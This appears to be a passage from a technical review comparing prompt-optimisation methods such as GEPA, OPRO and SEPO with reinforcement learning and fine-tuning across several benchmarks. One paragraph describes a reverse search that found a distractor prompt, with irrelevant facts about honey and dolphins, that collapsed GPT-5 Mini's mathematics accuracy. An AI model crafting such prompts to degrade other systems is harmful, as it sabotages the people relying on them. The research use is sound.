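A small gain does not show that the worker could do no better, because the optimiser may have missed a better prompt. An older study, *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024), tested Yang and colleagues' OPRO method on school mathematics problems. Each model was both worker and optimiser, which makes it easy to confuse the worker's limits with the optimiser's.

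| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 24.26% | 29.81% | "The correlation is present" |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32.75% | 31.24% | "Let's think about" |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 39.35% | 27.98% | "The correlation is present" |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.29% | 76.92% | A sentence about solving "grade school mathematical problems" |

LLaMA-2 70B scored 39% with a well-known five-word instruction, 11 points higher than with its own instruction. The lower score was therefore evidently due to the search for instructions rather than the worker's ability. With LLaMA-2 13B, accuracy also depended heavily on the text that asked the model for new instructions, ranging from 10.39% to 31.24% across four versions of that text.

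Zhang and colleagues concluded that small models cannot optimise their own prompts. They also kept LLaMA-2 13B as the optimiser and made Gemini-Pro the worker, which raised accuracy by 5%. This doesn't show what a strong optimiser could do for a LLaMA worker, so their experiment could not separate the effect of a weak worker from that of a weak optimiser.

Later work suggests that the conclusion was too broad. In the GEPA experiments, Qwen3 8B wrote its own prompts and still gained 9.62 points on average. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* that small models write poor prompts mainly because they get vague requests such as "generate a better prompt". They instructed a 7-billion-parameter model to be clear and precise, include brief reasoning cues and preserve the original information, then trained it on pairs of better and worse prompts. It rewrote each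 test question before the question went to the worker, Llama 3 8B, whose average over five benchmarks rose from 48.77 to 57.07. When Llama rewrote the questions itself, without that training, the average reached only 51.45.

*GFlowPO* varies the prompt writer and the worker separately. It trains the writer's weights using the worker's scores, so the writer can learn which wording works even if it can't explain why. The scores below are averages over six text-classification tasks.

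| Worker | Manual prompt | 2-billion-parameter writer | Best writer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.4 | 78.1 | 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 77.9 | 83.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.2 | 74.1 | 79.1 |
| Falcon 11B | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.7 |

For three of the four workers, a writer far smaller than the worker produced most of the gain. A larger writer added another four to six points. A weak writer therefore reduces the gain, but a search with good feedback can make up for much of its weakness.

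Giving two workers the same strong optimiser helps show the effect of the worker. *SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B as workers and Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, as the optimiser. SEPO edits the prompt one step at a time and shows the optimiser model which training examples the previous edit fixed and which it broke.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, start | Llama 3.1 8B, SEPO | Qwen3 8B, start | Qwen3 8B, SEPO |
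|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 0.0 | 58.2 | 5.3 | 54.7 |
| Formal fallacies | 44.5 | 50.8 | 46.0 | 75.7 |
| Logical deduction | 45.0 | 47.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
| Computer science questions | 44.7 | 46.7 | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| Economics questions | 57.5 | 58.8 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| Psychology questions | 56.7 | 58.7 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

The row for formal fallacies is the best evidence here for a capability floor. The worker has to decide whether an argument is valid, so guessing would score about 50%. Both workers started slightly below that, with almost the same score and the same kind of prompt. Qwen gained about 30 points and Llama gained six. GEPA produced the same pattern, with gains of 32.5 and 3.0 points. Two different optimisers found instructions that helped Qwen much more than Llama, which suggests that the worker is the limit. On logical deduction, Llama similarly gained only 2.3 of a possible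 55 points, while Qwen gained 7.6 of a possible 15.

A very low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks ability. On word sorting, Llama got nothing right with the starting prompt, which was a general request to understand, reason and answer, but got more than half right with the optimised prompt.

### Which failures an instruction can repair

Sorting the workers' mistakes by cause helps explain these differences. In an invented example, a shop charges £4.00 for the first 2 kg of a parcel and £1.50 for each further kilogram or part of a kilogram. A 4.3 kg parcel is 2.3 kg over, which counts as 3 kg, so delivery costs £4.00 + 3 × £1.50 = £8.50. A worker could get this wrong in four ways.

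| Failure | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Format | It writes "£8.50 for a parcel of 4.3 kg", and the scoring software reads the last number, 4.3 | "End with the charge and nothing after it." |
| Procedure | It knows the rates but charges for 2.3 kg without rounding up, and answers £7.45 | "Round the extra weight up before you multiply." |
| Knowledge | It has not seen the shop's rates and guesses £5.00 | Put the rates in the instruction |
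| Execution | It follows the right steps but works out 3 × £1.50 as £4.00, and answers £8.00 | No reliable one |

Format failures are the easiest to repair, because the worker already has the right answer. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 8B scored 15.7% on a set of programming tasks with the starting prompt, and all six optimisers raised its score to between 64.0% and 72.7%. Because every method produced such a large gain, the original problem was probably how the worker presented its code.

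An instruction can repair a procedure if the worker can carry out each step. SEPO's prompt for word sorting instructed Llama to copy the words exactly, count them once, sort them in a single pass and not go back over the list, because Llama invented words when it reread the list. Once Llama was sorting more reliably, it began to lose marks for formatting errors, adding commas and line breaks. The next edit specified a single line with spaces between the words. It fixed 17 training examples and broke 6, raising the number correct from 20 to 31.

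An instruction can supply knowledge the worker lacks only if that knowledge fits in the prompt, as a shop's rates easily do. The facts needed for unfamiliar questions in economics or psychology do not fit, and neither worker gained more than 2.4 points on those subjects.

Execution failures are the hardest to fix with instructions, though they are not sharply distinct from procedural failures. Telling a worker to write out an intermediate result can make a calculation more reliable, as it does with parity. But if the worker still makes the same error after writing everything out, more instructions are unlikely to help, and the worker needs a calculator, training or replacement by a stronger model.

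The four kinds of failure also explain how gains can shrink as models get larger, even though the weakest models gain little too. The example below gives invented results for three workers on 100 questions, before and after each receives a perfect instruction.

| Worker | Right at the start | Format failures | Procedure or knowledge failures | Execution failures | Right with a perfect instruction | Gain |
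|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 1 | 40 | 54 | 10 | 5 |
| Mid-sized | 45 | 3 | 40 | 12 | 80 | 35 |
| Strong | 79 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 11 |

The weak worker took the right approach to 60 questions but calculated correctly in only 6 of them, or 10%. Of those 6 answers, 5 were right and 1 was badly formatted; the other 54 contained slips. If an instruction leads it to the right approach on the remaining 40 questions, it should get about four of them right. Fixing the one format failure as well brings the gain to five. The mid-sized worker has the same 40 failures to repair, but it calculates correctly 80% of the time, so it recovers 32 of them and gains 35 in all. The strong worker calculates correctly 90% of the time but has few repairable failures left.

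With r for how reliably a worker carries out the right steps, and s for its score at the start, the largest possible gain is

gain = r − s

This is small when r is low, as with a weak worker, or when s is already close to r, as with a strong one. In the example, the mid-sized worker scores 80, while the strong worker scores 79 with a plain prompt and 90 with an optimised one. The weak worker has 95 points of headroom but can gain only five.

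Zhou and colleagues tested models that could already sort news stories and judge reviews quite well, so they would have seen only the falling side of this pattern. Llama's result on formal fallacies seems to be on the other side. Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite's five-point gain on bracket matching may be too, although its prompt came from a search on a different model. The formula is hard to use for prediction because nobody knows r until they have tried good instructions, and r differs between tasks. The same Llama model went from 0% to 58% on sorting words but hardly improved at detecting fallacies.

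### Moving a prompt to a stronger model

A developer might save money by running the search on a small worker and then giving the finished prompt to a larger one. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with GEPA by giving GPT-4.1 Mini, unchanged, the prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.00 points. Prompts that GEPA had optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 12.19, so the transferred prompts provided about three quarters of that gain. The transferred prompts also did better than those from MIPROv2 (5.64 points) and another optimiser, TextGrad (6.11), both of which had searched with GPT-4.1 Mini.

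| Benchmark | Gain with Qwen3 8B's prompts | Gain with GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 27.67 | 31.00 |
| PUPA | 11.48 | 15.90 |
| HoVer | 8.34 | 5.34 |
| AIME-2025 | 3.34 | 10.00 |
| IFBench | 2.04 | 4.93 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1.11 | 5.93 |

Results varied a lot between tasks. The borrowed prompts gave GPT-4.1 Mini 91% of the gain it got from its own prompts on HotpotQA, PUPA and HoVer, and 31% on the two mathematics benchmarks and IFBench. On HoVer, the borrowed prompts were better than its own. The first three tasks all involve a pipeline with several steps, and a prompt that explains what an earlier step has already done is useful to any model running a later step. Advice on solving competition problems may depend more on which mistakes a particular model makes. HotpotQA accounts for half of the average gain, so a developer with a different mix of tasks might see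 much less.

Advisor Models, which write new advice for each input, can also move between workers. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor with GPT-4.1 mini as the worker, on the easiest level of a tax-calculation benchmark that supplies the filing instructions and a person's details. They then used the same advisor with GPT-5.2 without further training.

| Worker | Alone | With the trained advisor | Gain in points |
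|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% | 18.4 |

The paper's headline improvement of 27.4% for GPT-5.2 is relative. The test had only 25 items, so the gain amounts to four or five more correct answers on average. Still, GPT-5.2 gained more than the worker the advisor had trained with, and the gap between them grew from 2.4 points without the advisor to 8.8 with it. The two models may have scored similarly alone because both misapplied the same tax rules, and GPT-5.2 may have been better at carrying out the corrections.

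The results were different for translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers and little written material. The score measures how closely the output matches a reference translation, and a human expert gets 51.6. An advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised that model's score from 33.1 to 45.8, almost level with GPT-5's 46.2 without advice. GPT-5 with the same advisor reached only 47.8. Asawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 could already work out most of what the advisor had learned. GEPA's fixed prompt did not help GPT-4o mini, which scored 33.0 with it. The missing knowledge, which the advisor stored in its own weights, was probably too extensive or varied to fit in one instruction.

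A third advisor, trained to make Gemini 2.5 Flash repair software in fewer steps, cut Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3 without reducing the number of successful repairs. It also cut the steps taken by GPT-5, a model from another company, by about an eighth.

However, an advisor can help only if it knows something useful that the worker doesn't. A trained 7-billion-parameter advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance on a set of mathematics problems. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to strong models being "maxed-out" on mathematics. But GPT-4o mini was a small model even when it was new, so it seems at least as likely that the advisor knew no mathematics that would have helped.

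### Moving a prompt to a weaker model

The clearest failure of transfer comes from grammar correction. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, wanted models to fix mistakes in learners' essays and leave everything else alone. Claude Opus 4.6 revised a detailed starting prompt separately for four workers, with occasional guidance from the researchers, who then tried every prompt on every worker. The score is

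F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

P is precision, the share of a worker's corrections that were right, and R is recall, the share of the errors that it corrected. The formula gives more weight to precision, so it penalises unnecessary changes more than missed errors.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50.74 | 55.80 | 57.56 | 55.23 |
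| Tuned on Qwen3-8B | **52.28** | 54.92 | 58.52 | 56.66 |
| Tuned on GPT-4.1-mini | 42.24 | **57.40** | 58.04 | 58.17 |
| Tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.52 | 56.97 | **59.47** | 58.22 |
| Tuned on Gemini 3 Flash | 23.64 | 54.13 | 58.36 | **59.04** |

Every worker did best with its own prompt, shown in bold. Among the three commercial models, prompts tuned on another model changed scores by between −1.7 and +3.0 points compared with the starting prompt. Qwen3-8B lost between 5 and 27 points with prompts tuned on the other models.

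With the Gemini prompt, Qwen's precision was 61.45%, slightly higher than with its own prompt, but its recall fell from 33.68% to 6.83% as it almost stopped making corrections. This seems to have happened because the prompt was meant to fix the opposite fault. Gemini 3 Flash changed too much with the starting prompt, so its revised prompt lists what to leave alone, allows only a few punctuation changes and includes an example that needs no correction. Qwen already missed about 70% of the errors, and further warnings against changing things made it miss more. Qwen may have followed the Gemini prompt closely, in which case its low recall doesn't show that it was too weak to carry out the instructions.

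Batch size complicates the comparison, because Karpo and Chernodub gave Qwen five sentences at a time with its own prompt but 15 with the prompts from the commercial models. Qwen made fewer corrections with larger batches, but this cannot explain the whole drop. With 15 sentences at a time, its recall was 21.05% using the Claude prompt and 18.02% using the GPT prompt, around three times as high as with the Gemini prompt.

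Prompts transferred better from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. On another set of essays, the prompt tuned on Gemini 3 Flash raised the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 62.59 to 67.08, and the one tuned on GPT-4.1-mini raised that of GPT-5.4 from 63.99 to 65.53. The prompt tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6, from 66.04 to 65.80.

Zhu and colleagues argue more generally that large models write long prompts full of instructions, which can overwhelm a small worker and make it miss the point. They give examples, but their own results suggest that this is not the usual outcome. Two of the prompt rewriters they used for comparison had learned from prompts written by larger models, and both raised the average score of all four small workers in the main test, though by less than the researchers' own rewriter did.

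On the chess benchmark, the researchers tried the best prompt from each of seven workers on the other workers. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. The prompt from Jev, the second weakest worker, improved the scores of all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, more than any prompt optimised on DeepSeek itself did. Flash Lite's best prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own worker, lowered the scores of five of the other seven. Most of those seven were weaker than Flash Lite, but Luna and Muse had higher starting scores, so not all of these transfers were to weaker workers.

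On balance, prompts seem to transfer more safely from weaker models to stronger ones than the other way. GEPA's borrowed prompts helped GPT-4.1 Mini on all six benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's grammar prompt changed the stronger models' scores by less than 1.5 points in either direction, while every grammar prompt transferred from a stronger model to Qwen lowered its score substantially. The evidence for harm is much more limited than the evidence for benefit, because it relies heavily on one small model and one task. When Sayana and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's bracket-matching prompt to a smaller and a larger model, both improved slightly.

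A stronger worker may be better at ignoring advice that does not apply to it, but it can still be misled. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to look for harmful prompts and found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt kept the task and the answer format but added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and the model ended most of its answers with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number. Ordinary transfers are unlikely to do this much damage, and a developer can check for problems by running the borrowed prompt once on the new worker's validation items. In GEPA's HotpotQA set-up, this would take 300 rollouts, compared with nearly 7,000 for a new search.

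## Direct tests against weight updates

A prompt search and a training run can be compared directly because both can start from the same model, examples and scoring software. In the best-known comparison, from the paper that introduced GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues adapted Qwen3 8B to six benchmarks with GEPA and, separately, with GRPO.

### GEPA against GRPO on Qwen3 8B

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead over GRPO | GEPA's rollouts |
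|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 19.00 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 2.73 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 13.66 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 5.19 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | −6.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 0.69 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 5.94 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark and gained 3.68 points on average. GEPA gained 9.62 points with far fewer.

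Most of the difference comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Without them, GEPA's average lead over GRPO falls from 5.94 points to 0.65. In both tasks, GEPA's feedback lists the documents the system failed to find, and the optimiser model can turn that list into a rule about what to search for next. GRPO receives only a score, so it has to discover the same rule by trial and error. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA, or three questions out of 300.

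GRPO beat GEPA on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Over five runs of each problem, GRPO got 57 of 150 answers right and GEPA got 48. GRPO's lead fits the theory that instructions help less when a task depends on carrying out long calculations reliably. But the lead is equivalent to only about two of the 30 problems, and on the other mathematics benchmark, LiveBench-Math, GEPA was ahead by less than one question.

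### What the rollout counts include

The paper's headline claim is that GEPA used "up to 35x fewer rollouts" than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, while GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's search then continued to 3,593 rollouts, because nobody could have known at 678 that it wouldn't find a better prompt. Over the full runs, GRPO used about six times as many rollouts as GEPA on average, with 3.4 times as many on HoVer and 13 times as many on the two mathematics benchmarks.

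Validation takes up most of GEPA's budget. On HotpotQA the optimiser model proposed 64 new instructions, and the three-item checks on them used only 384 rollouts. The other 94% or so of the budget went on the validation set. Three items are enough to show the optimiser model what went wrong, but not to measure how good the new prompt is. For a prompt that gets half its items right, the standard error is

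√(0.25 / n)

which is 29 percentage points with three items and 2.9 with 300. Counting training rollouts alone, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 to reach its best prompts. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a smaller validation set, or a changing subset of it, could make the search much cheaper.

The rollout count for GRPO appears to leave out validation. Training alone used 24,000 rollouts (500 steps of 48 each), and the researchers also ran validation every 20 steps. If they used all 300 HotpotQA validation items each time, that would add 7,500 rollouts. The published comparison is slightly unfair to GEPA on this point.

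The paper reports GRPO's rollouts but not its price, so it can't show how much money a developer would save by choosing GEPA instead. GRPO ran on Qwen3 8B and needed one GPU with 80 GB of memory for training and separate GPUs to generate the rollouts. The paper's appendix gives costs only for the experiments with GPT-4.1 Mini, where GEPA cost $86 for all six benchmarks, or about $14 each. GEPA with the Merge step cost $67, MIPROv2 cost $76, and two other optimisers, Trace and TextGrad, cost $172 together.

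### Whether GRPO had enough training

A gain of 3.68 points is small for a reinforcement learning run, so GRPO may have stopped too early. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO often uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their training sets were also small, with 150 items for HotpotQA and 45 for AIME. At four items per step, GRPO went through the HotpotQA items about 13 times.

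The number of weight updates is also unclear. The researchers accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the training run, GRPO changed the weights only 25 times, which would explain much of the weak result. If each step is a pass over a single rollout, GRPO made about 1,200 updates.

Another objection is that the main runs used LoRA. Agrawal and colleagues checked this by training all the parameters on a simplified version of HoVer with two searches and a single model call. GEPA led by a similar margin. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain GEPA's lead on HoVer, but the check covers only one task, where GEPA already had a large advantage. The researchers tried several learning rates by hand for both kinds of training, which is reasonable but not thorough.

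Longer training runs in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) gave different results. These runs also used Qwen3 8B, with CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. The two tasks were CodeIO, which involves predicting what a piece of code will output, and HoVer-hard, a difficult version of fact checking across several documents.

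| Task | Before | GEPA | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% |

GEPA achieved 40% of the gain from reinforcement learning on CodeIO and 44% on HoVer-hard. The CodeIO result comes from step 1,100 of a run with 256 rollouts per step, so it took about 280,000 rollouts. GRPO's whole rollout budget in the GEPA paper would have covered fewer than 100 of those steps.

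Lakshya Agrawal, who led the GEPA paper, is also a lead author on this one, so it is not an independent replication. The team is unlikely to be biased against GEPA, though, and they now write that prompt optimisation "cannot by itself typically match" the gains from training. The tasks differ from the original six, so the new results do not overturn the old table, but they do suggest that its ranking depends on the budget.

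*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) is the closest check from a separate team. It compares reinforcement learning with LoRA to a prompt search similar to GEPA, using much larger open-weight models. On mathematics, where the model was the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, the prompt search beat reinforcement learning on two of three competition tests and lost on the other. The reported percentages imply differences of less than four points on all three, and four points is about one problem on a 30-problem test like AIME.

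On questions that require several web-style searches, gpt-oss-120b scored 44.2% after reinforcement learning and 34.0% after the prompt search. In GEPA's test on HotpotQA, the source of some of these questions, prompt search had beaten reinforcement learning. One possible reason for the difference is the starting prompt, which already told the worker to search, think about the results and write new queries that build on them. GEPA's starting prompt was a single line, so the optimiser had to find these steps itself. The test had only 64 questions, and most of Zhang and colleagues' results come from single runs.

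### Small language models and a robot arm

Other studies report much larger advantages for training, but they compared it with unoptimised prompts. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) tested three versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuning | Difference in points |
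|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 48.5% | 82.0% | 33.5 |
| GPT-2 | 49.5% | 85.5% | 36.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 53.5% | 87.0% | 33.5 |

The researchers wrote the prompt themselves, as a plain template with a few labelled reviews, and did not search for a better one. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the prompts did little better than chance. These models have fewer than 400 million parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so one would expect them to be near the minimum capability that prompting requires.

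The set-up also favours fine-tuning. The prompted model had to write out a recognisable label, while the fine-tuned model worked as a classifier that always picks one of the two labels. Some of the gap may therefore come from answers in the wrong format. The paper describes both methods as using the same five reviews, but 82% to 87% accuracy after training on five reviews would be remarkable. It also mentions a training set of 800 reviews, and if the fine-tuning used those, the comparison was unequal.

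Fine-tuning made the models less sensitive to wording. When Raja and Vats changed the labels from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad", accuracy dropped sharply for the prompted models, especially the largest, but stayed high for the fine-tuned ones. A developer with a very small model should probably fine-tune it, but the experiment offers little guidance for a modern model with 8 billion parameters.

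The robot study is more careful. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, wanted a simulated robot arm to carry objects higher. The arm runs on OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and a written command and outputs movements. They measured the change with a style score:

style = (new carrying height − usual height) / usual spread

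The spread is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model's normal carrying heights, which is about 22 mm on the two training tasks. A score of 1 therefore means the arm carries the object about 22 mm higher.

For the weight updates, Tcheng and Zhu trained just 256 numbers that control a small, structured change to the model's weights. They used GRPO in one set of runs. In another, they used an evolution strategy, which tries random changes and moves towards those that score well.

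| Method | Style score | Success on the two training tasks | Success on eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.00 | 99% | 96% |
| Adding "high" to the command | 0.09 | 100% | 96% |
| GRPO | 2.93 | 93% | 54% |
| Evolution strategy | 5.78 | 92% | 24% |

The prompt raised the arm by about 2 mm, and the evolution strategy raised it by 120 to 135 mm. But the stronger update also ruined most of the model's other skills. Multiplying the update by a number below 1 partly fixed this without further training. At 0.6 of its full strength, the GRPO update raised the arm by 32 mm instead of 65 mm, and success on the other tasks recovered to 93%.

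Tcheng and Zhu tested only a prompt with a single added word. They did not try "lift the bowl well above the table" or an automatic search, so the result does not show that optimised prompts fail here. There is still good reason to expect little from them. The model had learned from 130 tasks whose commands name a goal, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and it may never have learned to connect words about height with how it moves. If so, a better instruction would not help, and the weights have to change. The study covers one behaviour in simulation, with one training run per setting.

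### Alternating between prompts and weights

A developer who can train a model can use both methods. In 2024 Soylu, Potts and Khattab introduced BetterTogether, which alternates prompt optimisation with supervised fine-tuning on a pipeline of model calls. A better prompt can give the worker more correct attempts to learn from, and after training, a different prompt may suit it best.

It is not obvious which step should come first. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) tested several orders with Qwen2.5 7B, using MIPROv2 to optimise the prompts. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), HotpotQA, and identifying iris species. Each score is the average of three runs, followed by its standard deviation.

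| Order | GSM8K | HotpotQA | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, then prompts | 83.1 ± 1.1 | 44.6 ± 1.4 | 84.0 ± 2.0 |
| Prompts, then weights | 79.6 ± 6.4 | 43.9 ± 4.1 | 83.3 ± 4.2 |
| Prompts, weights, prompts | 77.6 ± 10.6 | 43.4 ± 0.9 | 84.0 ± 8.0 |

Training first looks slightly better, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On GSM8K the three-step order scored 85.3% in one run and 65.6% in another.

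Later methods replace supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. A 2025 method called mmGRPO optimises the prompt once, then trains the weights with that prompt. Tiwari and colleagues found that this was no better than reinforcement learning alone. It scored 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, against 41.4% and 19.7% for reinforcement learning alone. The worker started out better with the optimised prompt, but it eventually learned the same things from training alone. A much larger budget for the prompt search did not help either.

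Their own method, Fast-Slow Training, keeps going back and forth:

1. Run GEPA on the current worker and keep between four and eight prompts that do well on different problems.
2. For the next six training steps, have the worker attempt each problem under all of these prompts.
3. Compare all the attempts at a problem with each other, and update the weights to favour the better ones.
4. Run GEPA again on the changed worker, starting from the previous prompts.

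Suppose the worker makes two attempts with each of four prompts. Both attempts with prompt A succeed (a reward of 1) and the other six fail (0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. The update makes the worker more likely to repeat what it did with prompt A. If the software compared only attempts that used the same prompt, the two rewards in each group would be identical and the worker would learn nothing from this problem. Comparing across prompts raised the CodeIO score from 39.3% to 40.7% in a test with two prompts, but made no clear difference on HoVer-hard.

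Fast-Slow Training reached 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on HoVer-hard, two to three points above reinforcement learning alone. On both tasks, it needed 51% fewer rollouts to match reinforcement learning's best score, even counting GEPA's rollouts. On CodeIO, each training step took about twice as long as with reinforcement learning alone, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in rollouts.

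The resulting weights work best with their own prompt. In a separate evaluation on HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 21.2% with that prompt, 17.9% with a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original model, and 11.6% with the starting prompt. The order of training and prompt optimisation also matters. Running GEPA after reinforcement learning had finished raised the score from 16.4% to 19.3%, which recovers more than half of the advantage of alternating the two and is much simpler.

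Alternating also left the worker better able to learn a new task. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a worker on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then on HoVer-hard, its HoVer-hard score fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A worker that had learned mathematics through Fast-Slow Training then learned HoVer-hard almost as well as an untrained one. They attribute the difference to Fast-Slow Training changing the weights less, because the prompts supply part of what the worker needs for the task. The robot arm's lost skills are a similar side effect of changing the weights too much, and fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's safety training.

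Zhang and colleagues independently built a similar method that needs no extra rollouts to score prompts, because it ranks them by how well they do during training. At each step it tries three prompts on the same problems and tracks which tend to win, using a rating system borrowed from video games. It then makes a small edit to the best prompt based on its successes and failures. Combining this method with reinforcement learning scored higher than either alone on all four of their tests. The largest improvement over reinforcement learning alone was on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the score rose from 38.8% to 45.1% after training on easier problems.

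Two other methods extend the idea. *P²O* (2026) uses optimised prompts only for problems that the worker almost never solves unaided, then trains the worker to manage without those prompts. *WHALE* (2026) alternates between training the worker and searching for a better harness, which includes the prompts and the code and tools around the model. It trains the worker on attempts that pass an automatic check, then proposes new harnesses for the updated worker and keeps the best.

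### Conditions that favour each route

Whether prompt search or reinforcement learning works better depends mostly on how many examples and rollouts a developer can use. With 45 to 150 training items and a few thousand rollouts, GEPA beat GRPO on most tasks, because an optimiser model can draw a general rule from a handful of failures. Prompt searches also tend to stop improving sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments the search improved quickly and then levelled off, and in Tiwari and colleagues' much longer runs reinforcement learning overtook it by a wide margin. It makes sense to search for a prompt first, and to consider reinforcement learning once the search has stalled and tens or hundreds of thousands of rollouts are feasible. Supervised fine-tuning uses no rollouts, so these limits don't apply to it. Databricks has compared it with GEPA on business tasks.

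Feedback matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If the worker solves a problem with probability p and makes 12 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹²

This is 72% when p is 10%, but only 11% when p is 1%. Written feedback can help even when every attempt fails. Tiwari and colleagues showed this with a puzzle about finding a path between two points in a network. The untrained worker almost never solved it, and reinforcement learning alone made no progress for about 250 steps. With GEPA added, the worker began to succeed at around step 50, because the feedback identified where each path went wrong and the optimiser model could turn that into advice.

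A prompt search gets much less information when the feedback is a bare score and the scores are noisy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3 8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. GEPA scored each response by whether it agreed with one person's verdict on the same situation. After about 8,000 scoring calls, it had found no instruction that beat the original. People disagree about these situations, so there may be no rule that predicts which verdict a particular person gave, and an optimiser model that looks for one in a few examples will mostly find noise.

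The better method also depends on whether the worker lacks information or a habit. Information belongs in the prompt if it fits there, as the facts about the HotpotQA pipeline do, but a whole language such as Kalamang is too large. Training has the advantage for habits, which the worker must carry out reliably at every step, such as holding an object high or avoiding slips in a long calculation. When Tiwari and colleagues separated the contributions of prompts and weights on mathematics, nearly all of the rise from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights. However, the worker in that experiment was poor at following instructions, which would have reduced the contribution of the prompts.

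A model that improves with training may not have needed new skills. Tcheng and Zhu cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning on just 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5 7B from 76% to 91% on school mathematics. Thirteen parameters can hold very little mathematics, and the experimenters suggest that the update mainly changed the style of the model's answers. An optimised prompt might have produced much of the same gain, so it is worth trying a prompt search before concluding that a task needs training.

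## Company reports and the cost of each route

Companies mostly want a smaller model to match a larger one because the larger one costs too much to run. The most detailed public account of switching to a smaller model is Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization*. Databricks sells Agent Bricks, a platform for building AI agents. Its researchers tested whether GEPA could make an open-weight model good enough at extracting information from documents to replace Claude.

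### An open-weight model against Claude Opus 4.1

The test was IE Bench, which Databricks built itself. The worker reads a document and fills in a structured record, as a clerk might copy the parties, dates and payment terms of a contract into a form. The documents come from areas such as finance, law, commerce and healthcare. Some are more than 100 pages, and some records have more than 70 fields.

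With the baseline prompt, Claude Opus 4.1 came first. gpt-oss-120b was the best open-weight model, but it also trailed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers then tried three optimisers, MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA. GEPA consistently did best, but a search took two to three hours, compared with about one hour for the others.

| Worker | Optimiser model | Gain in points | Serving cost relative to gpt-oss-120b |
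|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | 4.0 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.8 | about 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.4 | about 90 |

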